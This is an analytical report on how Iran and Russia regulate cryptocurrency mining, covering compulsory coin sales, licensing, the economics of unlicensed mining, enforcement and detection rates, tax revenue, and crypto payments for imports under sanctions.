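In April 2021 the central bank told banks and licensed money changers that they could pay for imports with coins from authorized Iranian miners, but gave no further details. A few weeks later it banned trade in other cryptocurrencies, in wording quoted by ProPakistani. CoinDesk's *Iran's Central Bank Reportedly Bans Trading of Crypto Mined Abroad* (2021) describes the ban as an attempt to slow capital flight and notes that the bank had not explained how it would control coins arriving from abroad. Bitcoins are interchangeable, so officials would have to trace coins from licensed miners' declared addresses.

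The supply of approved coins was then repeatedly interrupted. Within weeks of the ban on foreign coins, the government suspended all mining. It let licensed miners restart on 22 September 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Iran ban on cryptocurrency mining*, but ordered them to stop again that December, when cold weather strained the grid. In June 2022 the energy ministry announced it would cut power to all 118 licensed centers, the third halt in a year according to Blockworks' *Iran Cracks Down on Crypto Miners as Electricity Demand Surges*. These orders hit licensed miners hardest because their farms had known addresses and meters, while unlicensed miners could continue until someone found them.

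The payment system was not ready either. In 2022 Alireza Peyman-Pak, the deputy trade minister in charge of promoting trade, said officials were still "finalizing a mechanism" for it, Blockworks reports. On 9 August he announced the first official import order using cryptocurrency, worth $10 million, and promised that such payments would be widely used with target countries by late September.

The announcement was narrower than many headlines suggested. The original Persian post, reproduced in The Media Line's *Cryptocurrency* (2022), refers to the registration of an import order, and Business Today's *Iran makes first import order worth $10 mn using cryptocurrency* (2022) translates it the same way. Registering an order does not show that the supplier received any coins or that goods arrived. The post did not name the cryptocurrency, and Cyprus Mail's *Iran makes first import order using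 cryptocurrency* (2022) reports that the Tasnim news agency did not either. The goods are also uncertain, since Peoples Gazette's *Iran approves using crypto for imports to bust sanctions* (2022) says they were cars, but Iran Times (2022) says Peyman-Pak did not specify what Iran had bought.

The announcement does not connect the order to an Iranian mine. The licensed farms had lost their grid power seven weeks earlier, so unless it had been restored, any coins they supplied would have been mined earlier. Blockworks put Iran's share of world bitcoin mining at 0.2% in January 2022. Even at the high average revenue of 2021, that share would have earned about $2.8 million a month, so all the mining measured in Iran would have needed three and a half months to produce $10 million. The true total was probably higher, because miners hide and because January fell during the winter shutdown. Licensed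 miners may have supplied the coins, but an importer could equally have bought them from someone else.

Later that month the government approved a fuller regulation, though Central Banking's *Iran legalises crypto for imports* calls it a law. The trade minister, Reza Fatemi Amin, said on 28 August that it covered authorization to use cryptocurrencies and the supply of fuel and electricity for mining. According to Filterwatch's *Cryptocurrency Mining Regulations*, it also required the industry ministry's permission to import, make, sell or maintain mining machines, and put transfers of licences under the ministry's supervision. Meanwhile the central bank reminded Iranians that trading coins within Iran was still illegal.

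By the end of 2022, officials had therefore created a legal route from a licensed mine to a foreign supplier, but they had publicly announced only one order, which can't be traced along the whole route. Lob cites an Elliptic estimate that mining gave Iran access to hundreds of millions of dollars a year for imports. That figure describes what the country's miners could earn, not how many coins the central bank received or what import bills those coins paid. Alavi, who worked in the industry, said in late 2020 that legal mining produced too little to meet the foreign-currency needs of one factory.

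### Whether the compulsory sale survives in 2026

Accounts from 2022 describe the duty to sell as current law. Digitalmoneybox's *Iran Starts Licensing Crypto Miners Under New Regulatory Framework* lists it among miners' obligations, and Lob described it the same way in December. No repeal seems to have been announced since. But Allahdad's October 2026 remarks on licensed farms were about their electricity and did not mention coins going to the central bank. The duty may well remain law, but there is no good evidence that the authorities still enforce it.

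Most recently, on 2 December 2026, parliament approved the first article of a bill against unauthorized use of electricity, gas and other fuel for mining, according to ПРАЙМ's *В Иране признали незаконным майнинг криптовалюты без разрешения властей* (2026). Offenders would pay two to four times the cost of what they used and lose their machines, and repeat offenders could go to prison. Approving the article does not make the whole bill law, and the article does not change the rules on the sale of coins.

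The currency rules around the sale have changed much more. Iranian exporters previously had to sell much of their foreign earnings through a state platform at an official rate, often far below the market rate. Since war broke out in February 2026, the central bank has in effect let them bring money home in cryptocurrency, sell it on the open market or spend it directly on imports, according to a Financial Times report summarized in InternetUA's *Іран послабив валютні обмеження та дозволив ширше використовувати криптовалюти для торгівлі* (2026). One businessman close to the regime said the bank doesn't ask how the money was transferred. The central bank declined to comment.

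This relaxation applies to exporters, and no official has said that it covers miners. But it weakens the case for a compulsory sale. The 2020 rule made sense if importers had few other legal sources of cryptocurrency. An importer who can now get coins from an exporter has less need of a licensed miner, and a miner who must accept an official rate is worse off than an exporter. The central bank can also buy dollar stablecoins directly, as it did in 2025.

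Iran has also moved from refusing to recognize domestic cryptocurrency trading to controlling the exchanges where it happens. In January 2025 it stopped rial payments at all exchanges, affecting more than 10 million users, according to Iran Times (2025). On 5 December 2026 it restricted remote withdrawals from eight exchanges for three days, according to المنتصف نت's *إيران تفرض قيوداً على سحب العملات المشفرة من 8 منصات* (2026). Controls on exchanges apply to coins from any source, including the unlicensed mines that the compulsory sale never covered.

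## Why most Iranian mining stayed outside the licence system

Most of Iran's mining has been unlicensed since at least 2021. Miners welcomed legalization in 2019, then complained about the power tariffs and mined illegally instead, according to Financial Tribune. The prices they faced explain most of that choice.

### The miner's calculation

A miner who stays unlicensed keeps cheap power and can sell coins at the market price, but the authorities may find the machines. Hiding pays better than taking a licence when:

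p × L < S + D

Here p is the chance that the authorities catch the miner within a year, and L is what the miner then loses in machines and fines. S is the power subsidy the miner keeps, which is the difference between the licensed price and the price the miner actually pays, multiplied by the electricity used. D is the loss the miner avoids by not selling coins to the central bank at an official rate.

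An Antminer S21 XP running all year uses about 31,900 kilowatt-hours. Licensed farms are charged 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the real cost is about 8 cents if the utility converts the bill into rials at the official rate, as in the earlier example. Iranian households paid 0.4 cents, the lowest price among 142 countries in Shafaq News' *Iraq ranks 7th globally for cheapest electricity in 2025* (2025). The gap of 7.6 cents makes S about $2,430 a year. At the hashprice of 1 October 2026, the rig's coins are worth about $3,970 a year, so the 20% exchange-rate gap assumed earlier makes D about $790. Staying unlicensed is therefore worth about $3,220 a year per machine, three-quarters of it from cheaper electricity.

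The saving depends on what a miner pays for power. Iran has raised prices for customers who use more than 300 kilowatt-hours a month, according to Kurdistan24's *Iran Hikes Electricity Prices Amid Crippling Blackouts, Fueling Public Outcry*, and one S21 XP uses almost nine times that. If the increase brought a home miner's price to 2 cents, S would fall to about $1,920. Miners with free power save more. Naharnet (2024) reported that mosques, schools and hospitals get free power and that many poor neighborhoods have free, unmetered supply.

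The government could shrink S by charging licensed miners less. *Notification of Electricity Purchase Tariffs from Industrial Power Plants* (Dehghan, 2025) lists what the state pays small generators in the hot season, from 3,580 rials per kilowatt-hour off-peak to 12,371 at peak, or roughly 0.4 to 1.4 cents at mid-2025 exchange rates. A licensed price of 3 cents would have covered those payments and cut S to about $830. But the generators probably burn subsidized gas, so the payments understate what the power costs the country.

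### How much mining is unlicensed

Sykes reported in *Blaming its energy usage, Iran bans crypto mining after widespread blackouts* (2021) that in May 2021 the state power company, Tavanir, counted 50 licensed centers using a combined 209 megawatts, and that about 85% of mining was unlicensed. If the 85% is a share of electricity use, all Iranian mining used about 1,390 megawatts. Tavanir's other 2021 count, of 24 centers with 310 megawatts, would put the total near 2,070 megawatts.

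By March 2025 a Tavanir deputy estimated that about 700,000 illegal rigs were using around 2,000 megawatts, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* (2025). If licensed farms still used 209 to 310 megawatts, illegal rigs accounted for between 87% and 91% of the power used for mining.

I wouldn't treat the number of rigs and the number of megawatts as two pieces of evidence.

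Dividing 2,000 megawatts by 700,000 machines gives 2.9 kilowatts each, the draw of a typical rig, so somebody probably calculated one figure from the other. A month earlier, bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025) had cited estimates that three times as many machines remained active as Tavanir had seized, or about 720,000.

Officials also contradict themselves. In May 2025, Mohammad Allahdad, then a deputy director of Tavanir, said illegal mining drew more than 4,000 megawatts, according to Shafaq News' *Crypto mining strains Iran’s power grid, threatens summer blackouts* (2025). In July he put the figure at nearly 2,000 megawatts, according to Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran’s power shortage* (2025). He said this was about 5% of national consumption, but demand was then above 70,000 megawatts, so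 the share would have been less than 3%.

The closest thing to a measurement of illegal mining came during the 2025 war with Israel. When the internet went down, national power use fell by 2,400 megawatts, and Tavanir attributed the drop to more than 900,000 illegal rigs. Rigs stop mining when they lose contact with their pool, but war also closes offices, shops and factories, so mining probably accounts for only part of the drop.

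Tavanir has a reason to prefer high figures for mining, because it has to explain the blackouts. Even Allahdad blamed mining for only 15 to 20% of the power deficit. Global Voices' *Iran faces twin crises* (2025) reports that Iran loses roughly 13% of its electricity in transmission, which is well over twice the share of electricity that Allahdad attributed to mining. Stimson Center's *Iran turns to Turkey and Azerbaijan amid energy shortages* adds that demand has grown twice as fast as generation since 2018, and that drought has cut hydroelectric output. Mining still makes the shortage worse, because if miners really use 2,000 megawatts on a hot afternoon, that power is unavailable to other users.

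### Shutdowns, informers and raids

The seasonal shutdowns that began in 2021 mainly affect licensed farms, so each one gives miners another reason to avoid a licence. In the first, from 26 May to 22 September, those farms lost a third of a year's production but still had to pay for buildings and staff.

Iran's measured share of world mining was 6.9% in June 2021, according to Blockworks, during an Iranian ban on all mining. China's crackdown that month inflated the figure by shrinking the world total, and some Chinese miners may have been posing as Iranian ones. Still, the share is unlikely to have been that high if most Iranian machines had stopped.

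The government pays people who report hidden machines. The 2019 rules offered informers up to 20% of the damages the state could recover, CoinGeek reported. In 2024 Tavanir offered $725, and by July 2025 the top reward was 200 million tomans, about $2,300. *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026) reports that the authorities were still offering rewards in June 2026. A neighbor may notice the heat or the voltage drops before the utility does. But an owner with ten S21 XPs gains about $32,000 a year by staying unlicensed, and could pay a neighbor more than the state offers to keep quiet.

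Raids seem to have pushed miners into smaller sites. Over the 18 months to January 2021, the authorities closed 1,620 farms that used a total of 250 megawatts, according to Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000*. That is about 150 kilowatts per farm, enough for 50 or more machines. In Alborz province, near Tehran, officials shut 26 farms between March and June 2025 and found only 168 machines, six or seven per farm. Masih Alavi, who runs the licensed mining company Viraminer, told Naharnet that miners rent several apartments and split their machines between them. Police then have to search many more sites to seize the same number of machines.

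Tavanir reported more than 240,000 seizures in the three years to March 2025, or about 80,000 a year. If 700,000 machines were still running, the chance of losing a given rig was roughly 10% a year. *İran polisi* (Odoğlu, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the head of Iran's economic security police announced 7,556 seizures and 733 detentions in four months. At that rate, the yearly chance would be about 3% for the same 700,000 machines. The true chance could be higher if Tavanir's own teams seized additional machines, or if far fewer than 700,000 were running. Farms with military protection presumably face less risk than the average.

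Iranian police pursue the owners of mining machines. They detained one person for every ten machines they seized in 2026, compared with one arrest for every 120 in Malaysia.

### The December 2026 bill

Existing rules allow the authorities to confiscate an unregistered machine and fine its owner up to three times the machine's value. But Iran International reported that Iran had no dedicated law on the offence when Tavanir's chief executive asked the judiciary to act against miners in December 2024.

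On 2 December 2026, parliament approved the first article of a bill that would fill that gap by amending the law on unauthorized use of water, electricity, telephones, sewerage and gas, according to ПРАЙМ. Offenders would have to pay two to four times the value of the energy they used and would face confiscation, and repeat offenders could go to prison. Parliament still has to finish voting on the bill, and then the Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists that reviews legislation, has to approve it.

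Mining statistics in the debate also changed as officials repeated them. In July 2025 an Iranian mining regulator said that producing one bitcoin on old machines could take as much electricity as 440 households use in a year. In December 2026 Osman Salari, spokesman for parliament's legal and judicial committee, said that mining equipment uses as much in an hour as 440 homes in Tehran.

How much the bill would deter miners depends heavily on the price courts use to value the electricity. The table below gives the yearly chance of detection above which the owner of an S21 XP would do better to stop hiding. It assumes the machine is worth $3,000, inspectors can prove a full year of use, and the bill's payment replaces the existing fine.

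| Penalty | Loss if caught | Chance needed at October's hashprice | Chance needed at December's hashprice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confiscation only | $3,000 | Over 100% | 58% |
| Confiscation and the largest existing fine | $12,000 | 27% | 15% |
| Bill, four times the household price | $3,510 | 92% | 50% |
| Bill, twice the licensed price | $8,110 | 40% | 22% |
| Bill, four times the licensed price | $13,220 | 24% | 13% |

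In the first row, "over 100%" means that an owner still profits even if they lose the machine every year. In the last column, unlike the others, the miner's alternative to hiding is to switch off, because a licensed farm paying the full tariff loses money at the hashprice of 6 December 2026. Hiding is then worth only what the rig earns after its power bill, about $1,750 a year before cooling and repairs.

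A detection rate of 3 to 10% is below every figure in the table. At December's low revenue, the figures for the harshest penalties come fairly close to that range, but only if judges impose those penalties in full. The bill would also be a much weaker deterrent if inspectors could prove only a few weeks of use, which is likely where miners have bypassed the meter.

An older machine such as the Antminer S9, a 2016 model, might be worth $50 and earn about $150 a year on household power at October's hashprice. A fine of three times its value would deter the owner only if the chance of detection were at least about 75%. But the S9 uses a lot of electricity for what it earns, so if courts charged for a year of that electricity at twice the licensed price, a chance of about 8% would be enough. This charge could therefore drive out much of Iran's oldest equipment at roughly the detection rate of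 the early 2020s, while owners of new machines carried on.

### Iran's hashrate since 2020

Estimates of Iran's share of world mining have varied widely. Figures from an industry ministry spokesman in September 2022 implied about 8%, while an Iranian cryptocurrency analyst put it below 0.1% in December 2024, according to Iran International.

| Date | Estimated share or hashrate | Source |
|---|---|---|
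| January–April 2020 | 3.4% | Cambridge, in Sykes |
| June 2021 | 6.9% | Blockworks |
| August 2021 | 3% | Cambridge data behind the IMF's estimate |
| January 2022 | 0.2% | Blockworks |
| September 2022 | About 8% | Industry ministry, in Iran International |
| December 2024 | Under 0.1% | Iranian analyst, in Iran International |
| Early 2026 | About 9 EH/s, or 0.9% | Philpot |
| After the February 2026 strikes | About 2 EH/s, or 0.2% | Philpot |

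Some of the movement is real, since licensed farms were under a winter shutdown in January 2022. But the official power figures and the estimates from mining data can't both be right. With rigs that need 25 joules per terahash, 2,000 megawatts would produce about 80 EH/s, nearly nine times Philpot's figure for early 2026. Even if every machine were an S9, which needs about 100 joules per terahash, they would produce 20 EH/s. Tavanir probably overstates miners' power use, and Philpot's data probably miss many miners who hide their location. Some rigs may also mine other cryptocurrencies.

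The fall from 9 to 2 EH/s in early 2026 has two obvious explanations. American and Israeli strikes began on 28 February, and war can destroy farms or cut off their power and internet. Mining revenue was also low, which could have led miners to switch off even without war damage.

Low revenue could well have stopped licensed farms. At a real cost of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 25-joule rig needs a hashprice of $48 to cover its electricity, and the hashprice was below that even in October 2026. Low revenue explains much less about the unlicensed majority. At December's record low, an S9 still earned about 0.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, twice the average household price of electricity. Low revenue also hit miners everywhere, yet Philpot's estimate for Kazakhstan fell by only 29% over a year, compared with nearly 80% for Iran in a few months. The war better explains such a sudden drop, although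 low revenue may have discouraged owners from replacing lost machines.

Some of the missing hashrate may still be running. A miner who loses a normal connection can switch to a satellite link, which may make the rig appear to be in another country. In the same four months that police seized the 7,556 rigs, they also seized 997 Starlink satellite terminals, though most Iranians who buy one presumably just want uncensored internet.

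The seizures suggest that 2 EH/s is too low. Police said the rigs they took drew about 27 megawatts, or 3.6 kilowatts each, which is far more than an S9 draws and closer to the draw of a recent model. At 25 joules per terahash, those machines would have produced about 1.1 EH/s. If Iran had only 2 EH/s left after the strikes, the police would have removed about half of its mining in four months.

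## Russia's register of miners and its permission to pay abroad in cryptocurrency

Russia wrote its mining rules five years after Iran. Registered miners report their coins to the tax service and pay tax on them, but unlike Iranian miners, they don't have to sell them to the central bank. Since September 2026, any Russian importer has also been allowed to pay foreign suppliers in cryptocurrency.

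### From a proposed ban to two laws

The Bank of Russia, the country's central bank, had proposed in January 2022 to ban mining, along with the issue and trading of cryptocurrency. *Blockchain Statecraft*, by Conway, Treiblmaier and Mkrtchyan, dates official hostility to February 2014, when the Prosecutor General's Office declared that "monetary surrogates" broke Russian law. The finance ministry drafted prison terms of up to seven years for anyone who issued a digital currency. The ministry later grew more tolerant, but the central bank still demanded a blanket ban.

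Russia invaded Ukraine a month after the proposal, and Western governments cut large Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use to arrange international payments. By 2024 Russia was also having trouble with payments to countries that had imposed no sanctions, because the United States had threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions for handling business linked to Russia's military industry. Rodeheffer (2024), in *Russia Legalizes Cryptocurrency Mining to Circumvent Western Sanctions*, reports that some Chinese banks refused to process trade with Russian importers. Payments took longer or failed, and Russia's central bank partly blamed these problems for an 8% fall in imports in the second quarter of 2024. That July, as Russia prepared to try paying abroad in cryptocurrency, the bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, warned that "the risks of secondary sanctions have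 grown."

The central bank conceded very little beyond foreign payments. Rodeheffer notes that, in a paper on financial markets published soon afterwards, the bank still ranked cryptocurrencies among the greatest risks to the economy. Москва 24's *Минфин и ЦБ выступили против параллельного обращения криптовалют с рублем в РФ* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the bank and the finance ministry still opposed letting cryptocurrency circulate alongside the rouble.

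President Vladimir Putin signed two laws on 8 August 2024, which the Moscow law firm KKMP lists as 221-FZ and 223-FZ. The first set rules for mining, and the second made possible a trial of cryptocurrency payments in foreign trade.

### The register and what it tells the state

Companies and individual entrepreneurs may mine only if they are on a register that the Federal Tax Service opened in November 2024. A second register covers operators of mining infrastructure, the firms that house and power other people's machines. Private individuals can stay off the register if their mining uses no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Russia Tax Agency Announces Income Declaration Submission Deadline for Individual Entrepreneurs, Miners* (2026). That is enough to run two Antminer S21 XPs nonstop, but not three. Iran's draft licence set a minimum of 30 kilowatts,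 which left miners this small no legal way to operate.

Russia also enforces registration through hosting firms, which may not serve a miner who should be on the register but isn't, according to *Подробный обзор закона о цифровых валютах и цифровых правах* (2026), a guide for businesses on the website of a city near Moscow. People with unspent convictions for economic crimes or crimes against the state may not mine, nor may anyone on the official lists of terrorists and extremists. The tax service can remove miners from the register if they break the rules repeatedly within a year.

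Registered miners have to declare how many coins they receive and the addresses that hold them. The Federal Tax Service's reporting format, which implements a government decree of 1 November 2024, also includes the address of the miner's pool. The tax service passes the reports to the central bank and to Rosfinmonitoring, the financial intelligence agency. Once a miner has truthfully reported an address, officials can follow every later payment from it without asking the miner again.

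The tax service can check a miner's declaration against reports from the hosting firm. It could also estimate output from the electricity bill and the type of machine, much as Iran planned to do. Coins are harder to trace once they reach a foreign exchange that mixes them with other customers' money. Conway and colleagues report that Rosfinmonitoring received 10.6 billion roubles in 2024 to develop software, over the years to 2030, for identifying cryptocurrency users. Spread evenly, the yearly amount is about three times what mining raised in tax in 2025, though the software is meant for all users, not just miners.

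### A trial for selected importers

Law 223-FZ let only some importers pay in cryptocurrency. It used an "experimental legal regime", which allows chosen firms to do what the law otherwise forbids. The Bank of Russia's *Cryptocurrencies and digital rights* (2024) explained that the bank would approve the programme, which would have a limited number of participants and a limited duration.

Rodeheffer lists the Chamber of Commerce, an association of electronics manufacturers, and importers of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Wiśniewska (2026), in *The Kremlin attempts to take control of Russia’s cryptocurrency market*, adds major exporters and banks. Sanctions authorities watch dual-use goods most closely, so buyers of these goods had the most to gain from avoiding cautious foreign banks. For everyone outside these groups, paying a supplier in cryptocurrency remained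 a legal risk as well as a commercial one.

### Regional bans and weak penalties

Russia bans mining outright where it thinks the grid cannot cope. By June 2026 the government had banned mining until 15 March 2031 in six republics in the North Caucasus and the four Ukrainian regions that Russia claims to have annexed, according to Москва 24's *Криптомайнинг в Московском регионе предложили запретить с 1 июля* (2026). CNews's *В Москве запретили заниматься майнингом* (2026) reports that in August the government added Moscow, the region around it and parts of Kursk region until the end of 2032. The allowance for small private miners does not apply in these places. Even a registered company there has to move its machines, switch them off or hide them.

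Russia is still drafting penalties for miners who fail to register. KKMP's *Обзор реформы крипторынка* (2026) describes one bill that would fine unregistered miners, and those who ignore a regional ban or the energy limit, between 100,000 and 10 million roubles (roughly $1,200 to $120,000). Courts could also confiscate their machines. A second bill would make unregistered mining a crime if it caused large losses or earned a large income, with up to five years in prison in the worst cases. In August 2026, two years after Putin signed the mining law, both bills had passed only the first of three readings.

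Meanwhile prosecutors have used other laws. In July 2026 CNews's *У депутата обнаружена нелегальная майнинг-ферма, замаскированная под пасеку* (2026) described a mining farm in a Siberian forest that was disguised as an apiary. A local deputy had founded the company behind it, and the authorities froze his property and his business partner's while a claim for damages went ahead. Such cases can ruin the owner of a big farm, but they are a cumbersome way to deal with thousands of people mining in their garages.

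Officials have also argued over who should supervise miners. A bill to move part of the job from the tax service to the finance ministry passed its first reading in January 2026. ПРАЙМ reports that the Duma's financial markets committee turned against the bill in November because the new cryptocurrency law had just confirmed the tax service in the role.

### What mining pays in tax

Law 418-FZ of 29 November 2024, in force since 1 January 2025, sets the tax rules, according to SEAMLESS Legal's *Taxation of mining and income from digital currencies* (2025). AK&M's *Vladimir Putin signed a law establishing the procedure for taxation of income* (2026) is dated 13 February 2026, but it probably describes the same law, because the provisions it reports match those of the 2024 law. Mining and the sale of coins are free of value-added tax. Companies count mined coins as income for profit tax, and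 individuals count them for personal income tax.

A memo by ФНС России, the tax service, explains how to calculate a miner's taxable income. The miner multiplies the coins received by that day's closing price on a large exchange, converts the result into roubles at the official rate, and deducts documented costs such as electricity, hosting and depreciation. The income arises when the miner gains control of the coins, not when they are sold. A miner who keeps coins while the price falls can therefore owe tax on more income than the coins bring in when sold.

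The farm of 100 S21 XPs from the Iranian example shows how Russia's profit tax differs from a compulsory sale. Suppose the same farm in Russia pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for power and has other deductible costs of $15 per MWh. At the hashprice of 1 October 2026, it mines $32,594 of coins in a month and makes a profit of about $15,500. Profit tax at the standard 25% takes about $3,900, or 12% of the coins' value, compared with the 20% lost to the assumed exchange-rate gap in Iran. At the hashprice of 6 December, the Russian farm makes a loss and owes no profit tax, while an Iranian farm that kept running would still lose 20% of its coins' value. Russia's tax is therefore easier on miners in a bad year, but it also raises little revenue then.

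Mining was a poor source of tax revenue in 2025 too. The tax service put miners' tax liabilities for the year at about 567 million roubles, or $7 million, according to *Russia Crypto Mining Tax Revenues Lag Despite Rising Use* (2026). MEXC's *Russia to Collect $7M in Crypto Mining Taxes for 2025* (2026) divides this into 483 million from companies and 84 million from individuals. The Stolypin Institute's press release of 19 March 2025 had suggested that mining could bring in 50 to 60 billion roubles a year, about a hundred times as much, if the state brought it out of the shadow economy. Other projections were lower. MEXC's *Russia to collect far less crypto mining tax than expected* (2026) puts revenue at about a tenth of what was expected and attributes the shortfall to more expensive electricity, regional bans, a weak dollar and bitcoin, and the many farms that declare nothing.

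The energy ministry estimates that miners use 16 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If that is right, the treasury collected about 44 cents of tax per MWh. Even at December's depressed hashprice, a state could in principle take up to $39 per MWh from the newest machines. State-owned power companies also earn money from miners. But according to Conway and colleagues, the state grid company, Rosseti, loses about 1.3 billion roubles a year to miners who steal power, which is more than twice the tax collected.

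The sum also looks small compared with the value of the coins mined. Russia has roughly a sixth of world hashrate, which would have earned about $2.7 billion in 2025 at an average price near $100,000 a coin. A company tax bill of 483 million roubles implies taxable profits of only about $24 million. High power costs and depreciation could greatly reduce the industry's reported profit, but it is hard to believe they eliminated nearly all of it.

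More tax rules are planned. Halvorsen (2026), in *Putin orders crypto tax rules for January start*, reports that Putin asked the government and parliament in December to have them in force by the new year. The bill, which has not yet become law, would treat an owner's oldest coins as sold first and tax non-residents at 30%. KKMP adds that it would set out how companies determine the market price of coins they have mined.

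### What Law 282-FZ lets a miner do

On 4 August 2026 Putin signed Law 282-FZ, which replaced a patchwork of cryptocurrency rules with a single system. Most of it took effect on 1 September. Its strictest rule, which requires Russian residents to trade through licensed or registered intermediaries, starts on 1 July 2027. The law changed the market around miners, but KKMP found that it reproduced the 2024 mining rules almost in full.

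Much of how the law treats coins depends on where they are held. The law creates digital depositories, Russian firms that hold cryptocurrency for their customers and record who owns it. Owners may also keep coins in a private wallet outside that system. The table below combines accounts of the law by the law firms KKMP, Pepeliaev Group (*Blockchain has been enshrined in law*) and ALRUD (2026).

| Use of mined coins | Legal? | Who has to take part |
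|---|---|---|
| Keeping them in a private wallet | Yes | Nobody, but the miner reports the coins and the address |
| Selling them to a foreign buyer | Yes, if no Russian depository holds the coins | Nobody |
| Paying a foreign supplier | Yes, under a foreign-trade contract | A Russian bank that registers the contract |
| Selling them to a Russian buyer | Yes | An intermediary such as a broker or crypto exchange, from 1 July 2027 |
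| Paying for goods or services in Russia | No | – |

A mining company in Siberia that earns one bitcoin can sell it to a dealer in Hong Kong and leave the money in a foreign bank account, because a companion law dropped the requirement to bring such proceeds back to a Russian bank. The company can also spend the coin on new rigs from a Chinese manufacturer, provided that a Russian bank has registered the contract, but it can't use the coin to pay its electricity bill.

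The company could also sell the coin to a Russian importer, such as one that buys medical equipment. From July 2027 that sale must go through a broker or another intermediary, and the coin must be held in a Russian depository. The importer may then send it from the depository to a supplier abroad. Russia therefore has the kind of legal route from a mine to a foreign supplier that Iran tried to build, but the miner chooses whether to use it and negotiates the price.

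Direct sales between two Russians become illegal on the same date. KKMP notes that the law sets no penalty yet for the buyer or the seller, though banks will have to block payments to anyone they suspect of running an unlicensed exchange business. The law also removed one incentive to declare cryptocurrency to the tax service. Under the previous rules, a court would protect a person's cryptocurrency only if the owner had declared it. The Constitutional Court objected to this condition in January 2026, and the new law drops it.

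### No duty to sell, but a power to create one

The law does not require miners to sell their coins, and those who do sell can avoid Russian intermediaries by finding a foreign buyer. KKMP reports that the companion law lets the government, with the central bank's agreement, require residents to repatriate digital currency. This is the closest the government comes to a power to compel sales, and it has not been used. A repatriation rule would typically make exporters or miners bring coins or proceeds back into Russian accounts, but it would not by itself make them sell to the state. Russia has gone further with foreign currency, ordering exporters in February 2022 to sell 80% of their foreign-currency earnings.

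The law gives the government a second, vaguer power. According to Pepeliaev Group, it can set a special regime for cryptocurrency that differs from the rest of the law if the central bank and the Federal Security Service agree. The permitted grounds include defence and the country's economic interests. If the government badly needed the coins, it could probably use one of these powers to impose a compulsory sale without going back to parliament, and it already has a list of miners and addresses it could use to enforce one.

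For now, Russia gets information, a little tax and a supply of coins that importers may use. Miners pay their tax in roubles, so the government doesn't get foreign currency from them. This suits Russia, which still earns a great deal from exports and mainly has trouble getting payments through. Iran's central bank had more reason to want the coins because it was short of foreign currency to hand out.

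Letting miners keep their coins should also make them more willing to register, because registering doesn't force them to sell. But an unregistered miner still avoids income tax, may pay a household tariff or nothing for power, and stays off a list that could be dangerous if it leaked. Wiśniewska sees a conflict between the Kremlin's wish for a fully registered market and its need to shield the assets from sanctions.

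### How many miners have registered

Registration started quickly but then stalled. More than 1,000 miners and operators had signed up by the end of May 2025, 70% more than in February, according to www1.ru's *Over 1,000 miners registered in the Federal Tax Service register* (2025). CNews's *Майнинг охладился* (2026) reports an analysis by the consultancy Quattor Advisory, which counted 1,473 participants (819 entrepreneurs and 654 companies) on 1 October 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, the register gained 365 participants and lost 375, its first net fall.

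The fall came entirely from entrepreneurs, whose number dropped by 50 while the number of companies rose by 40. Quattor blames low mining revenue, ageing machines, internet disruptions and the energy ministry's draft plans to raise miners' power prices two- to fivefold. Entrepreneurs' exits also show up in the figures sooner, because closing a sole proprietorship takes a few days and closing a company takes about four months.

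Few of the 375 seem to have been expelled. About 65% left by choice, and most of the others were entrepreneurs who had closed their businesses. Roughly 16 companies were removed for other reasons, including breaches of the rules. In nearly two years, the tax service has not removed any miners for breaking the money-laundering law, either because registered miners are unusually compliant or because enforcement is weak. Some of those who left may still be mining, which is illegal if they run more than two machines.

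The share of mining outside the register is much less certain. Conway and colleagues cite estimates for 2024 of 136,600 mining farms with a combined capacity of more than 11 gigawatts, about 8 gigawatts (73%) of it illegal. By that count, the register covers about 1% of farms. Some farms are small enough to be exempt, but the average capacity on these estimates is 80 kilowatts, roughly ten times the household limit.

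There are good reasons to doubt the 73%, however. The register opened only in November 2024, so being unregistered can't be what made most of those farms illegal. The 11-gigawatt capacity is also implausibly high. With rigs that need 25 joules per terahash, it would produce 440 EH/s, more than 40% of the current world total and far above Russia's measured share of about 17%. The energy ministry's 16 billion kilowatt-hours is implausibly low. It averages 1.8 gigawatts, too little to produce Russia's measured hashrate even if every machine were an S21 XP. About 3 to 5 gigawatts would fit the hashrate better. Most farms are probably unregistered, but the registered ones include the biggest, so nobody can say with confidence whether most of the computing power is unregistered too.

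### Will it help importers?

The government's case for the new law rests heavily on trade. In *Russia introduces cryptocurrency regulation* (2026), the Bank of Russia promised that exporters and importers could use cryptocurrency in cross-border payments "without limitations", in any coin and from any wallet. In Zamakhina (2026), *Вводится регулирование криптовалют на российском рынке*, the Duma member Kaplan Panesh said the law ended a legal vacuum that had kept businesses from using cryptocurrency in foreign trade. Another member, Sergei Chizhov, expected firms to pay suppliers in China, India and Turkey through chains of intermediaries. He said this would get around sanctions because Western regulators see only payments in dollars and euros.

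The main stablecoins move on public ledgers, as bitcoin does, so Chizhov is wrong about what regulators can see. The better argument for the law is that it extends a permission once limited to selected firms. A medium-sized importer that used to pay through an unofficial broker can now put the arrangement in a contract, show it to its bank and auditors, and go to court if the broker disappears with the money.

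Russian specialists were sceptical from the first day. *За границу дозволено* (Ilina, 2026), an article published in the newspaper Izvestia on 1 September, concluded that legalization would not simplify payments for importers. One risk it considered was the blocking of USDT, the dollar stablecoin. A Russian law can't prevent such blocking, make a Chinese factory accept coins, or protect the factory from secondary sanctions if it does. Having to register the contract may even deter some suppliers, because a Russian bank would then have a record of who received cryptocurrency and for what.

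Official figures do not yet show how much foreign trade Russia settles in cryptocurrency. The finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said in December 2024 that companies had begun to use bitcoin mined in Russia for foreign trade, but gave no total. The larger published figures cover more than trade. The finance ministry's estimate of 50 billion roubles a day, about $650 million, covers all cryptocurrency turnover, and Wiśniewska notes that most of it took place on foreign platforms. Migunov (2026), in *Цифра имеет значение*, gives 3.7 trillion roubles for cryptocurrency used in foreign trade, mining and saving combined. A deputy governor of the central bank said in November that the bank did not expect very large turnover on the new domestic market, ПРАЙМ reports.

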